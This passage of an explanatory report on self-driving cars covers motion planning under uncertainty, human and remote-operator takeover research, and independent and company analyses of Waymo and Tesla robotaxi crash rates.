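| Brakes at 1 m/s² | 3 m/s² | 0.3 seconds |
| Brakes at 1.6 m/s² | 1.6 m/s² | 0.6 seconds |

Holding speed is risky because the car may then have to brake at 8 m/s², which is close to the most a car can manage on a dry road. Braking gently at first lets the car cope whether or not she swings out, but adds a third of a second. If she is likely to swing out, braking at 1.6 m/s² is more comfortable overall.

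The forecast probabilities can also lead the planner to a bad choice. If the forecast gave her only a 1% chance of swinging out, holding speed would score best on average, but the car would need emergency braking in about one in 100 such passes. The limit on braking should therefore apply to each future separately rather than to the average. A badly calibrated forecast can then make the ride slower or less comfortable, but the planner will still reject any plan with a dangerous branch.

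*Interaction and Decision Making-aware Motion Planning using Branch Model Predictive Control* (2023) compared two planners approaching a traffic light of unknown color. The first drove as though the light were green but kept a plan for stopping. The second weighed both colors and slowed down in advance. They did about equally well when red was unlikely, but the second did better when red was likely. Together with Bouzidi and colleagues' collision results, these findings make a good case for contingency planning. But a planner can prepare only for the futures it considers, and *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that most such planners don't explicitly consider who might be hidden from view.

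### When the road is blocked or control returns

A blocked road can invalidate the car's route as well as its plan for the next few seconds. The car must first determine whether the blockage is an obstruction or a queue that will soon move. If the road is closed, the software removes it from the map of possible routes and searches for a new route. The planner then needs a legal way out, perhaps a three-point turn, and new forecasts of how the people it meets while turning will move. PDM-Closed could find a new route on the map but might be unable to reach it, since it can't change lanes.

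Apple's network learned to re-route without a separate search program. When the researchers placed an obstruction 156 meters ahead, it took another way to its goal. In another test, closures forced three streams of traffic to merge without signals, and all the vehicles succeeded reliably only after the full billion miles of training. The simulator reported the obstructions directly to the network, so these tests didn't measure whether it could recognize them. *Fail2Drive* (2026) tests recognition as well. According to *BLUE* (2026), the benchmark pairs 100 familiar routes with 100 altered but otherwise identical ones, and some of the alterations require the car to stop for a fully blocked road.

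When a person has driven for a while and hands control back to the car, the old plan is useless. After three seconds at 13 meters a second, the car is 39 meters from where that plan began. The software must find the car's position and lane again, check which road users are still there, and forecast their movements from fresh tracks. It must also use the car's motion history with care, because the last few seconds reflect the person's decisions. A model like *AutoE2E* might continue a swerve that the person made for a reason that no longer applies. After a minimal risk maneuver, the software must also determine whether it is safe to move.

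Cao and colleagues' test comes close to this situation, since the planner has to start from a position it didn't plan, up to 2 meters to either side of the human's. But they removed starting points that were off the road or facing the wrong way, and a car may be in such a position after someone has swerved to avoid a crash.

### One network or several, cameras or more

The experiments don't show whether end-to-end or modular designs drive better. All the planners tested in nuPlan were given the positions of other road users instead of having to detect them, so their scores barely test the main argument for end-to-end training, which is that less information gets lost between perception and planning. The Michigan assessment of Autoware's modular software and the trial of *AutoE2E* differed too much to be used to rank the two designs.

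Designers are combining learned planners with rules and separate components. Dauner and colleagues found that all the top entries in the 2023 nuPlan contest corrected a learned planner with rules. *AutoE2E*'s developers plan to use separate networks for quick reactions, reasoning and scene prediction. Waymo trains its modules jointly but has a separate validation layer. Tesla's complaint about codifying human values is an argument for learning the planner, but it doesn't show that one network should do everything.

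There is even less public evidence about sensors. Tesla uses only cameras because of cost, and Waymo adds lidar and radar for safety, but neither company has published a controlled test of its choice.

Comparing the two fleets can't answer the question either, because they also differ in software, maps, cities and supervision. A fair experiment would train the same planner twice, once with lidar and radar and once without, and run both versions in closed loop on the same routes, including at night and in fog. Waymo could do much of this in its learned simulator, although the result would depend on how realistically the simulator reproduces each sensor's failures.

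## Experiments on people taking over from the automation

When the planner can't handle a situation, a person may have to take over the driving. In a development car this is a test driver, and in a Level 2 car it is the owner. Both should already be watching the road. At Level 3, which engineers call "conditional automation", the owner may be reading or watching a video when the car alerts them to take over. If nobody is at the wheel, only a remote operator can help.

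### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described why operators of industrial plants and aircraft have difficulty taking over from automation. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who gets the hardest work and the least practice. Skills fade without use, but a takeover usually means that something has gone wrong, so the operator needs to be more skilled than usual at that moment.

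Suppose a car needs its owner's help once every 100 miles, and the owner drives 10,000 miles a year. The owner takes over 100 times a year and, with that much practice, gets it wrong 1% of the time, or once a year. The maker then improves the car until it needs help only once every 10,000 miles. If the owner, now out of practice, gets 20% of takeovers wrong, that is one bad takeover every five years. Bad takeovers have become only five times rarer, even though the car needs help 100 times less often. These figures are invented, but they show how an owner's loss of practice can cancel much of the gain from better software.

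Bainbridge also noted that operators in manually controlled plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A driver taking over from the automation may have only a few seconds to get a feel for the traffic.

### A typical experiment

Researchers usually study takeovers in a driving simulator. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), Liang, Kästle and colleagues put 57 drivers in a mock-up car on a simulated two-lane motorway. While the software drove at 100 kilometers an hour, the drivers watched a blue box move around a display and pressed a button when it returned to an earlier position. After 30 to 60 seconds, the car signaled them to take over with three beeps and a text message. They then had seven seconds, or 194 meters, before the car reached a crash ahead. They had to change lanes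 to pass it and then hand control back to the software.

Each driver did this nine times, with different amounts of traffic and harder or easier versions of the task. The researchers recorded how quickly the drivers reacted, how close they came to a collision and where they looked, and asked them how well they thought they had done.

### How long people take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. On average, drivers took 2.72 seconds to brake, steer or press a button after a take-over request or a hazard. Averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

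To find out what makes people slower or faster, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same study:

| Difference between conditions | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Looking at a task that leaves the hands free | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Any request instead of none | −0.58 s |
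| Sound or vibration instead of only a visual request | −1.41 s (few studies) |

Drivers who have more time use more of it, for instance to check their mirrors. The average takeover time of 2.72 seconds is therefore not the fastest people can manage, and allowing drivers only that long would not be safe. A quick takeover may also be a bad one, because people react fastest in emergencies and may then brake or swerve too hard.

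An average also hides the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash. In one experiment, young drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.79. If their times followed a log-normal distribution, a common model for reaction times, about one driver in 20 would need more than seven seconds. The situation wasn't urgent, so some of them could probably have been quicker. But Zhang and colleagues point out that published averages leave out people who never responded.

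### Touching the wheel and understanding the road

Researchers disagree about when a takeover is complete. Some count it as complete when the driver puts their hands back on the wheel or presses a button. Others wait for the first deliberate input, usually turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and preferred the second definition. The time drivers take to get ready to drive hardly changes from one situation to another, which suggests that getting ready is mostly reflex.

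Even a deliberate input doesn't show that the driver understands the scene. In the motorway experiment, a driver could have both hands on the wheel after one second and still not know whether there was a car in the next lane.

That experiment's results also suggest that the speed and quality of a takeover depend on different things. Drivers who were more aware of their surroundings responded sooner, particularly in their reflexive reactions. Takeover quality depended more on "spare capacity", the gap between what drivers felt able to do and what the situation demanded. But the researchers measured spare capacity partly with questionnaires after each takeover, and drivers who had just done well may have rated their ability more highly.

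Experimenters often give distracted drivers seven seconds to take over, but the review cites evidence that drivers still understand the situation poorly after that long. The studies it covers recommend 5 to 15 seconds. From these recommendations, Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds plus a 6-second margin. If the warning comes much earlier, a driver who sees nothing wrong may treat it as a false alarm.

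A car at 65 miles an hour covers 29 meters every second:

| Interval | Seconds | Meters at 65 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Average takeover in Zhang and colleagues' analysis | 2.72 | 79 |
| Common warning time in experiments | 7 | 203 |
| Average takeover plus margin in the 2026 review | 8.65 | 251 |
| Longest average for one condition | 19.79 | 575 |

Some real cars give much less warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* examines two cars that drifted out of their lanes during tests. One issued its takeover request 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane and the other 0.47 seconds before, or 14 to 16 meters at 65 miles an hour. Drivers of these cars can't wait for the warning and must notice the drift themselves.

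### Lapses of attention and confusion about modes

To notice the drift, a driver has to watch the road for long periods when almost nothing goes wrong. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies from 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention on an uneventful source of information for more than about half an hour. A road is busier than a laboratory display, so half an hour is only a rough guide. Paid test drivers also have lapses, and the one in the fatal Tempe crash of 2018 was looking away from the road.

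Most takeover experiments are too short to measure this problem. The requests in the motorway experiment came within a minute, and in *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) participants started their secondary task about 60 seconds before the request. These experiments show how people recover from a task that has just begun to distract them, which may be easier than recovering from an hour of boredom.

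Drivers can also lose track of whether they or the car are in control, which researchers call mode confusion. In the motorway experiment, Liang and colleagues discarded 16 of 513 takeovers (about 3%) because the driver either took control before the request or forgot to press the button that switched modes. The count combines both errors, and only the second clearly suggests mode confusion. Discarding these takeovers makes sense in a study of reaction times, but they could be the ones that matter most on a real road.

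The simulated car in *Highly automated driving* let drivers take control with a pedal, the wheel or a button, so a driver who forgot the button could still have taken over. But an accidental nudge might switch off the automation without the driver realizing.

### Driver monitoring and practice

A camera that tracks the driver's eyes can warn someone who looks away for too long, and could also help the car estimate how long a takeover will take. The 2026 review describes visual attention as a strong predictor of delayed responses. Its text describes such signals as ready for deployment, but a table lists the evidence as "emerging" and notes that poor lighting or a blocked view can disrupt the cameras. Predicting a slow response also doesn't prevent it. A camera can detect that the driver is facing the road, but the driver may still be daydreaming.

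Practice makes drivers quicker to take over, at least in the short term. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, drivers were a second faster the second time, perhaps partly because they now expected a request. Most of the studies tested each person under several conditions, so their average takeover times are probably shorter than those of an owner who hasn't had a request in months. Bainbridge recommended regular simulator practice for anyone who might have to act quickly, and thought that the most reliable systems might need the greatest investment in training. Few car owners are likely to train this way voluntarily, but a company can require its remote operators to do so.

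### Remote operators

Remote drivers see the road after a delay, and a car moving at 13 meters a second travels 2 meters in 150 milliseconds and 6.5 meters in half a second. In *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving*, Musicant, Kuperman and Barachman (2025) had 29 students drive a simulated city route and found that a delay of 150 milliseconds was not significantly worse than one of 50. But steering and braking were slightly sharper with the longer delay, and a previous study found more sharp steering at 150 milliseconds, so a small effect is still plausible.

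Longer delays make driving worse. In an earlier simulation that they describe, a half-second delay cut driving speed by 30% and increased deviation from the intended path by 148%. An on-screen prediction of the vehicle's current position partly offset these effects. It made no difference in the students' experiment, probably because the delay there had little effect on driving.

In remote driving, delay comes both from the network and from the time the car takes to carry out a command. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) tested remote driving over a 5G mobile network and found that the total steering delay could reach 750 milliseconds. It judged the system safe only below 20 kilometers an hour.

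Remote drivers also have a limited view and can't feel the car move. *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload in Simulated Teledriving of a Vehicle* (Musicant, Botzer and Richmond-Hacham, 2024) tested 148 people in a simulation and found that a roof camera made most tasks faster and less frustrating than one at eye level, but did not change the collision rate. In *Revisiting Direct Control* (Kuczma, Tadeja and Nowicki, 2026), 18 people steered a real car-sized vehicle around obstacles. With an overhead lidar view added to the front camera, they finished faster and had a lower mental workload than with cameras alone. An earlier study, in which people watched such a view without driving, found that it sometimes hid important features. An operator who only monitors a car may therefore need a different display from one who steers it.

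Operators who give advice instead of steering can help several cars, but their attention is limited. *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) gave 23 people two minutes to guide between one and four simulated cars through road works. Average workload rose from 5.5 with one car to 9.5 with four, on a 20-point scale, and people missed more requests. They did best when the software offered several paths to choose from, and worst when they had to draw the path themselves.

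All the requests in this experiment arrived at once, which would be unusual in service but could happen if a road closure stopped several cars. Requests can also overlap under ordinary demand. An operator who looks after 15 cars that each need two minutes of help once an hour is busy half the time. If requests arrive at random, there is a 39% chance that another will arrive while the operator is handling the first.

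The best evidence on training comes from *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (Hans and Adamy, 2025), a study of 25 trainee remote drivers who together drove 14,292 kilometers on public roads in Las Vegas. A safety driver in the car corrected the trainees' mistakes 183 times, or about once every 78 kilometers. Two of these mistakes carried a significant chance of damaging the car. Corrections became much less frequent over the first 400 to 500 kilometers, after which progress slowed. In a questionnaire answered by 19 remote drivers, the most common difficulty was braking, which 11 found hard because they couldn't feel the car slow down.

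The study counted only the remote drivers' own errors, so the total rate of interventions would have been higher. The trainees drove the car continuously, which is easier than taking over from software in the middle of a problem. They did not drive in rain, in darkness or on roads with speed limits above 35 miles an hour. Hans works for Vay, the company that developed the system.

### From the simulator to the road

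Only 5 of the 129 studies in Zhang and colleagues' analysis used a real car. People in a simulator know they can't get hurt, so they may respond less urgently than they would on the road. They also know they are in an experiment, which may make them more alert. Zhang and colleagues argue that the direction of an effect can carry over to real roads even if the exact number of seconds doesn't. We can reasonably conclude that holding a phone delays a driver's response, but not that the delay is always 1.33 seconds.

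The 2026 review compares the simulator results with 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported. These took 1.14 seconds on average, less than half of Zhang and colleagues' figure. The manufacturers' drivers were probably test drivers who were already watching the road, while many simulator participants were busy with another task, so the difference doesn't show that simulators exaggerate takeover times.

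These experiments are also too small to establish how often takeovers fail. The motorway experiment had 466 usable takeovers. Even if every one had been perfect, the failure rate could still be as high as about one in 155, by the rule of three. The true limit would be higher, because each driver contributed several takeovers.

### Design the human out, or design the handover better

Some engineers conclude that a car should never depend on a person in an emergency. Bainbridge argued that failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the system. A Level 4 car follows this principle by stopping without a driver's help. Remote operators still handle the cases the software can't, but they can do so once the car is stationary or moving slowly. They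 are a poor backup in an emergency because the connection may fail.

Other researchers want to improve the handover. Liang and colleagues' review proposes adapting the warning to the driver:

warning time = predicted takeover time + margin

An attentive driver might need 2 seconds plus a 6-second margin, during which a car at 65 miles an hour travels 232 meters. A driver holding a phone might need 4 seconds plus an 8-second margin, or 349 meters. Warnings can also improve. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) reports that adding touch cues to a visual display made people more aware of hazards without increasing their workload. Zhang and colleagues recommend training drivers and banning handheld devices wherever an urgent takeover is possible.

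The better choice depends on how early the car can predict that it will need help. A map can show the end of a permitted freeway section minutes in advance, which leaves time for a good handover. If a child runs out from behind a van, the car has to respond by itself because there is no time for a handover. It must also be able to stop when the driver ignores a request to take over. The simulated car in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* lets people sleep with the seat reclined, then raises the seat and stops if they don't take over within 30 seconds.

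## Crash rates of cars driving without a human

Waymo publishes the crash record of its taxis over rider-only miles, which are miles with no human driver in the car. Since nobody is at the wheel to take over, the record reflects how the software drives with only occasional advice from remote staff. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta.

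Waymo compares its crashes with a human benchmark, an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The approximate counts below follow from its published percentages:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |
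| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |

The rate of crashes causing any injury is 0.67 per million miles, against a benchmark of 3.77. Both figures include crashes regardless of fault. In June 2026, a speeding SUV hit a Waymo that was waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, and the SUV's driver went to the hospital with serious injuries, according to a federal report reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. Under Waymo's rules, this counts the same as any other injury crash.

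Three is a small number, so chance could have affected it a good deal. If crashes follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, a count of 3 is compatible at 95% confidence with a long-run average between 0.6 and 8.8. That range is 85% to 99% below the 58 expected, a gap too large for chance alone to explain.

The definition of "serious" matters more. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if the police report grades someone's injury as incapacitating or fatal, and marks the case as unknown if it can't get the report in time. Companies use the word more freely in their own reports, which include two serious injuries in driverless Waymo crashes through 2024 and four in Waymo crashes between June 2025 and July 2026. Even if all six and the two deaths in 2025 belonged in the count, the reduction would be 86%, with an interval from 73% to 94%.

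### Differences by city and type of crash

Waymo's injury-crash rate is lower than the estimated rate for human drivers by 90% in San Francisco, 87% in Atlanta, 84% in Austin, 71% in Phoenix and 65% in Los Angeles. These percentages differ mostly because the human estimates do. The estimates range from 1.95 crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's own rate ranges only from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles.

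In Waymo's smaller markets, a record of no serious-injury crashes is weak evidence of safety. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in these crashes in Atlanta, where it has had none, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance. A fleet with the same rate as human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none.

The types of crash differ more:

| Injury crashes by type | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
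|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Following on from another crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's total. Without them, its injury crashes would be 89% below the benchmark instead of 82%. A car can do much less to avoid being hit from behind than to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 driverless Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 of those the Waymo had stopped at a stop sign or traffic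 light.

Waymo's caution may contribute to a few of these crashes. One car stopped because it had detected a "potential nearby emergency vehicle" that may not have existed, and another started to move, then stopped and put on its hazard lights. In both cases, another driver hit the car from behind. The review classed fault as mixed or unclear in only four of the 78 crashes, including the one with the girl in Santa Monica. In another of the four, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, which ran over his foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes.

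### How Waymo builds the benchmark

Waymo starts with police records of crashes and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because its own count includes every Waymo car in a crash. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo is right to count vehicles, since using the rate of crashes would make a fleet that crashed as often as everyone else seem to crash nearly twice as often.

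Waymo's benchmark for crashes with any injury includes a correction for crashes that people don't report. NHTSA researchers estimated that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo multiplies the recorded number by 1 / 0.68, or about 1.47. This national estimate may not fit each city. Without the correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 and the reduction from 82% to 74%. The benchmarks for airbags and serious injuries don't include the correction, and the reductions measured against them are at least as large.

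Waymo then adjusts for place. Crashes are more common in dense districts, so it gives each part of a county a weight according to how much its cars drive there. This is the choice that matters most, as a comparison with independent figures shows. In Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, calculated human crash rates for whole urban areas from 2021 to 2024, with no correction for unreported crashes:

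| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's cars | Waymo's benchmark | Benchmark without the 32% correction | IIHS's human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.27 |

Without the correction, the two methods give almost exactly the same rates in Phoenix and Los Angeles. In San Francisco, Waymo's figure is still 3.6 times higher. The most likely reason is that the IIHS rate averages the city with its suburbs, while Waymo drives mostly in the crowded center. The IIHS researchers may also have missed some crashes, because California's crash records often lack coordinates and had to be matched to the area by place name. However, they did the same in Los Angeles, where the figures agree.

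Waymo's local weighting seems reasonable, but it makes the 90% reduction in San Francisco depend heavily on a model developed at Waymo. With the IIHS rates as the benchmark in all four cities, human drivers would have had about 373 injury crashes where Waymo had about 176, a reduction of 53%. This comparison is too harsh on Waymo, because its count includes minor injuries that a human driver might never report. It still shows how much the size of the benefit depends on the benchmark, although Waymo does better than human drivers in every city.

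In 2026, Waymo refined the benchmark by matching the time of day as well as the place. Human drivers crash two to six times as often between midnight and 4 a.m. as they do on average, according to the company's summary, reproduced in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific*. They drive only 1.5% of their miles overnight, compared with about 6% for Waymo. If the overnight risk is four times the average, matching the hours raises the benchmark by about 14%. By this method, Waymo's cars had 359 fewer injury crashes than expected over 127 million miles, including 189 fewer between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. Waymo's figures for 271.3 million miles don't yet adjust for the hour, so they may understate the benefit in this respect.

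The late-night result also affects how to interpret the comparison, since many of the benchmark's drunk and exhausted drivers are on the road at night. The benchmark can show whether replacing today's drivers with Waymo cars reduces crashes, but not how those cars compare with attentive drivers like the one in Waymo's NIEON model. Waymo points out that nobody knows how many miles such people drive. CleanTechnica adds that Waymo's cars should be compared with other new cars, which have better safety equipment than the average car.

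### A check by outside researchers

Waymo takes its crash counts from reports it must file under NHTSA's Standing General Order. Since 2021, the order has required companies to report crashes in which automation was engaged within 30 seconds of the impact. These reports are the only national record of driverless crashes, but NHTSA designed the order to find defects, and the data is awkward to use for comparing crash rates. Until June 2025, companies had to report any contact, and in about 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mile an hour. Companies write the crash descriptions and can redact them, and they don't have to report how far their cars drove.

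To deal with this, Teoh and colleagues read the descriptions one by one. They reduced 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents, then removed those that weren't crashes, weren't on public roads or didn't involve the automation. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, of which 64 involved driverless Waymo cars. Those cars drove about 50 million miles, so they had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. This rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

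Results again varied by city. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, where its cars had driven little. Waymo cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo cars 40% less often than into human-driven ones, although with only 13 such crashes the true difference could be anywhere from 65% less to 3% more. There is therefore no sign that Waymo's braking leads to more rear-end crashes overall. Waymo cars were involved in three crashes with cyclists, about as many as expected at the human rate, but this is too few to detect a benefit.

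This is the best independent evidence available, although the mileage comes from Waymo. The judgments about which crashes people would report are subjective, but the federal data support them, since they record police involvement in 68% of the crashes coded "yes", 42% of those coded "maybe" and 16% of those coded "no".

The researchers also found that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. A human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could get hurt, so empty cars lower Waymo's injury rate without making its driving any safer. Of the crashes with an empty Waymo, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of those with people on board. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell just as much as injury crashes. This is a good argument that empty cars explain only a small part of the gap in injury rates.

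IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) concludes that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" and that the federal system can't monitor a large expansion. Reading every report by hand took too long even for the crashes through 2024.

### Earlier studies and insurance claims

Waymo's results have changed little as its mileage has grown. In *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues studied 7.1 million miles driven through October 2023 and found 85% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than the human benchmarks. They cautioned against drawing strong conclusions about minor crashes, because so many of those involving human drivers go unreported.

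A later peer-reviewed study by the same group at Waymo, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles through January 2025. It was the first with enough miles to draw statistical conclusions about serious injuries. The rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96% below the human benchmark (interval 87% to 99%), and no type of crash was significantly more common than for human drivers. In June, Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer serious-injury crashes over 220 million miles, almost the same as its latest figure.

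This consistency is encouraging because the fleet entered new cities and changed its software many times. However, each total includes all the earlier miles, so a recent deterioration would show up only slowly. Publishing separate figures for each quarter or software release would solve this for injury crashes, which are common enough at Waymo's current rate of about 34 per 50 million miles.

Insurance claims are a different measure because they depend partly on who was liable. A study led by the insurer Swiss Re covered 3.8 million miles and found that Waymo's cars had 76% fewer property-damage claims than human drivers and no bodily-injury claims. A second study, covering 25 million miles, found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims. It also made the comparison that CleanTechnica wanted, with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and the reductions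 were still 86% and 90%, so newer safety equipment explains very little of Waymo's advantage. But these studies aren't independent either. As NBC Bay Area notes, Waymo and Swiss Re wrote the second one together, and three of the six people who wrote the first also wrote Waymo's crash studies.

Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, analyzed nearly 100 million miles of Waymo's data in 2025. The main result reported in eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* (2025) is close to Waymo's own. Because he used data Waymo had released, his analysis checks the company's arithmetic more than its benchmark.

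### What the figures leave out

Waymo's comparison covers only five of its markets and leaves out freeways, where the company has driven too little for a statistical test. It also excludes crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, because police records of human crashes don't list vehicles that had no contact. This makes the two sides consistent, but it leaves out crashes that a car causes without being touched, which driverless cars may cause more often than people do.

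On a rainy morning in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't approved for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right lane just past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got around it in just over two minutes. Then an SUV swerved past it and collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two passengers complained of back pain. Waymo reported the crash to NHTSA, but its safety comparison excludes it for two separate reasons: it happened on a freeway, and nobody hit the Waymo.

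The crash rate includes crashes in which another vehicle hits a stopped Waymo on a surface street, but not blocked streets, delayed ambulances or illegally passed school buses.

### Deaths

Three fatal crashes had involved driverless Waymo cars by the end of August 2026, according to Reyes (2026), in *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?*, a law firm's page based on federal reports and police statements:

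- **San Francisco, January 2025.** A Tesla going about 95 miles an hour ran into a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo at a red light, according to Humanoid Liability, a site that tracks such cases. A man died, and police arrested the Tesla's driver.
- **Tempe, September 2025.** A motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo that had slowed to turn into a parking lot. The impact threw him into the path of another car, which hit him and drove off.
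- **Dallas, August 2026.** A car hit a man and threw him into the opposite lane, where he struck an empty Waymo, as CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) also reports. Waymo's own report puts the contact at about 5 miles an hour.

In all three accounts, a human driver or rider started the chain of events. But the accounts of Tempe and Dallas rely partly on Waymo, and Reyes notes that nobody has formally established the cause of any of the three. A more recent crash in Phoenix, on November 16, involved two Waymo cars and left one person with life-threatening injuries, according to *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (Wong, 2026).

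Waymo doesn't compare its fatal crashes with a human benchmark because it considers its mileage too low. A rough calculation supports this. In the IIHS data, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, about six would be expected in Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Two of the three fatal crashes happened within those miles (the Dallas crash came later and in another city). At the human rate, the chance of two or fewer would be 6%. This suggests that Waymo's cars are in fewer fatal crashes per mile than human-driven ones, but doesn't yet prove it.

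### Tesla's driverless miles

Tesla has released much less evidence. In July 2026, its AI chief said its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). "Notable" isn't a category in federal crash reporting, so the claim is hard to check.

Even if nobody was hurt in Tesla's 380,000 miles, that distance is too short to show that its cars are as safe as human drivers. By the rule of three, 380,000 miles without an injury crash gives an upper bound of 3 / 0.38, or 7.9, injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in Austin is 3.25, and the IIHS rate is 1.42. A fleet that crashed as often as human drivers would have a 29% chance of driving that far without an injury crash at the first rate and a 58% chance at the second. To show that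 it matched human drivers, Tesla would need 0.9 to 2.1 million miles without an injury crash, and about 18 million without a serious one.

*Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that Tesla had passed a million unsupervised miles by September 3. Tesla may therefore soon have enough for the first test, though its later total of 10 million may include supervised miles.

By November, the Cybercab had appeared in eight federal crash reports (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). Four involved driverless cars in Austin and four involved cars with a human supervisor. Most were minor. One car hit a pothole at 5 miles an hour, and another crossed a sidewalk and dropped off the curb at 3 miles an hour. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* says none of the four driverless cars was going faster than about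 5 miles an hour. It also says both reported injuries happened in high-speed runs with a test driver, but Loynds describes an injury in Austin at 5 miles an hour that required hospital treatment.

The reports of four Cybercab crashes don't include mileage, so they don't give a crash rate. Four crashes in one million driverless miles would be 4 per million, while four in five million would be 0.8. Waymo reports minor crashes too, and Jang found that its rate ranged from 2.9 to 10.2 crashes per million miles depending on the city. The Cybercab's record could therefore be good or ordinary.

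Tesla's robotaxis, including its Model Y cars, have had more than 40 reported incidents. In some of them a remote operator had taken control, and every reported takeover ended in a collision. Crash reports don't include takeovers that went well, so working out how often remote driving fails would also require the number of successful takeovers.

NHTSA has two open inquiries into the robotaxis. The first, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), covers whether Tesla treated some federal standards as inapplicable when certifying the Cybercab. The second, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), began in October after a member of the public sent three links to videos. The agency is still deciding whether the allegation justifies a full investigation.

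### Why supervised driving answers another question

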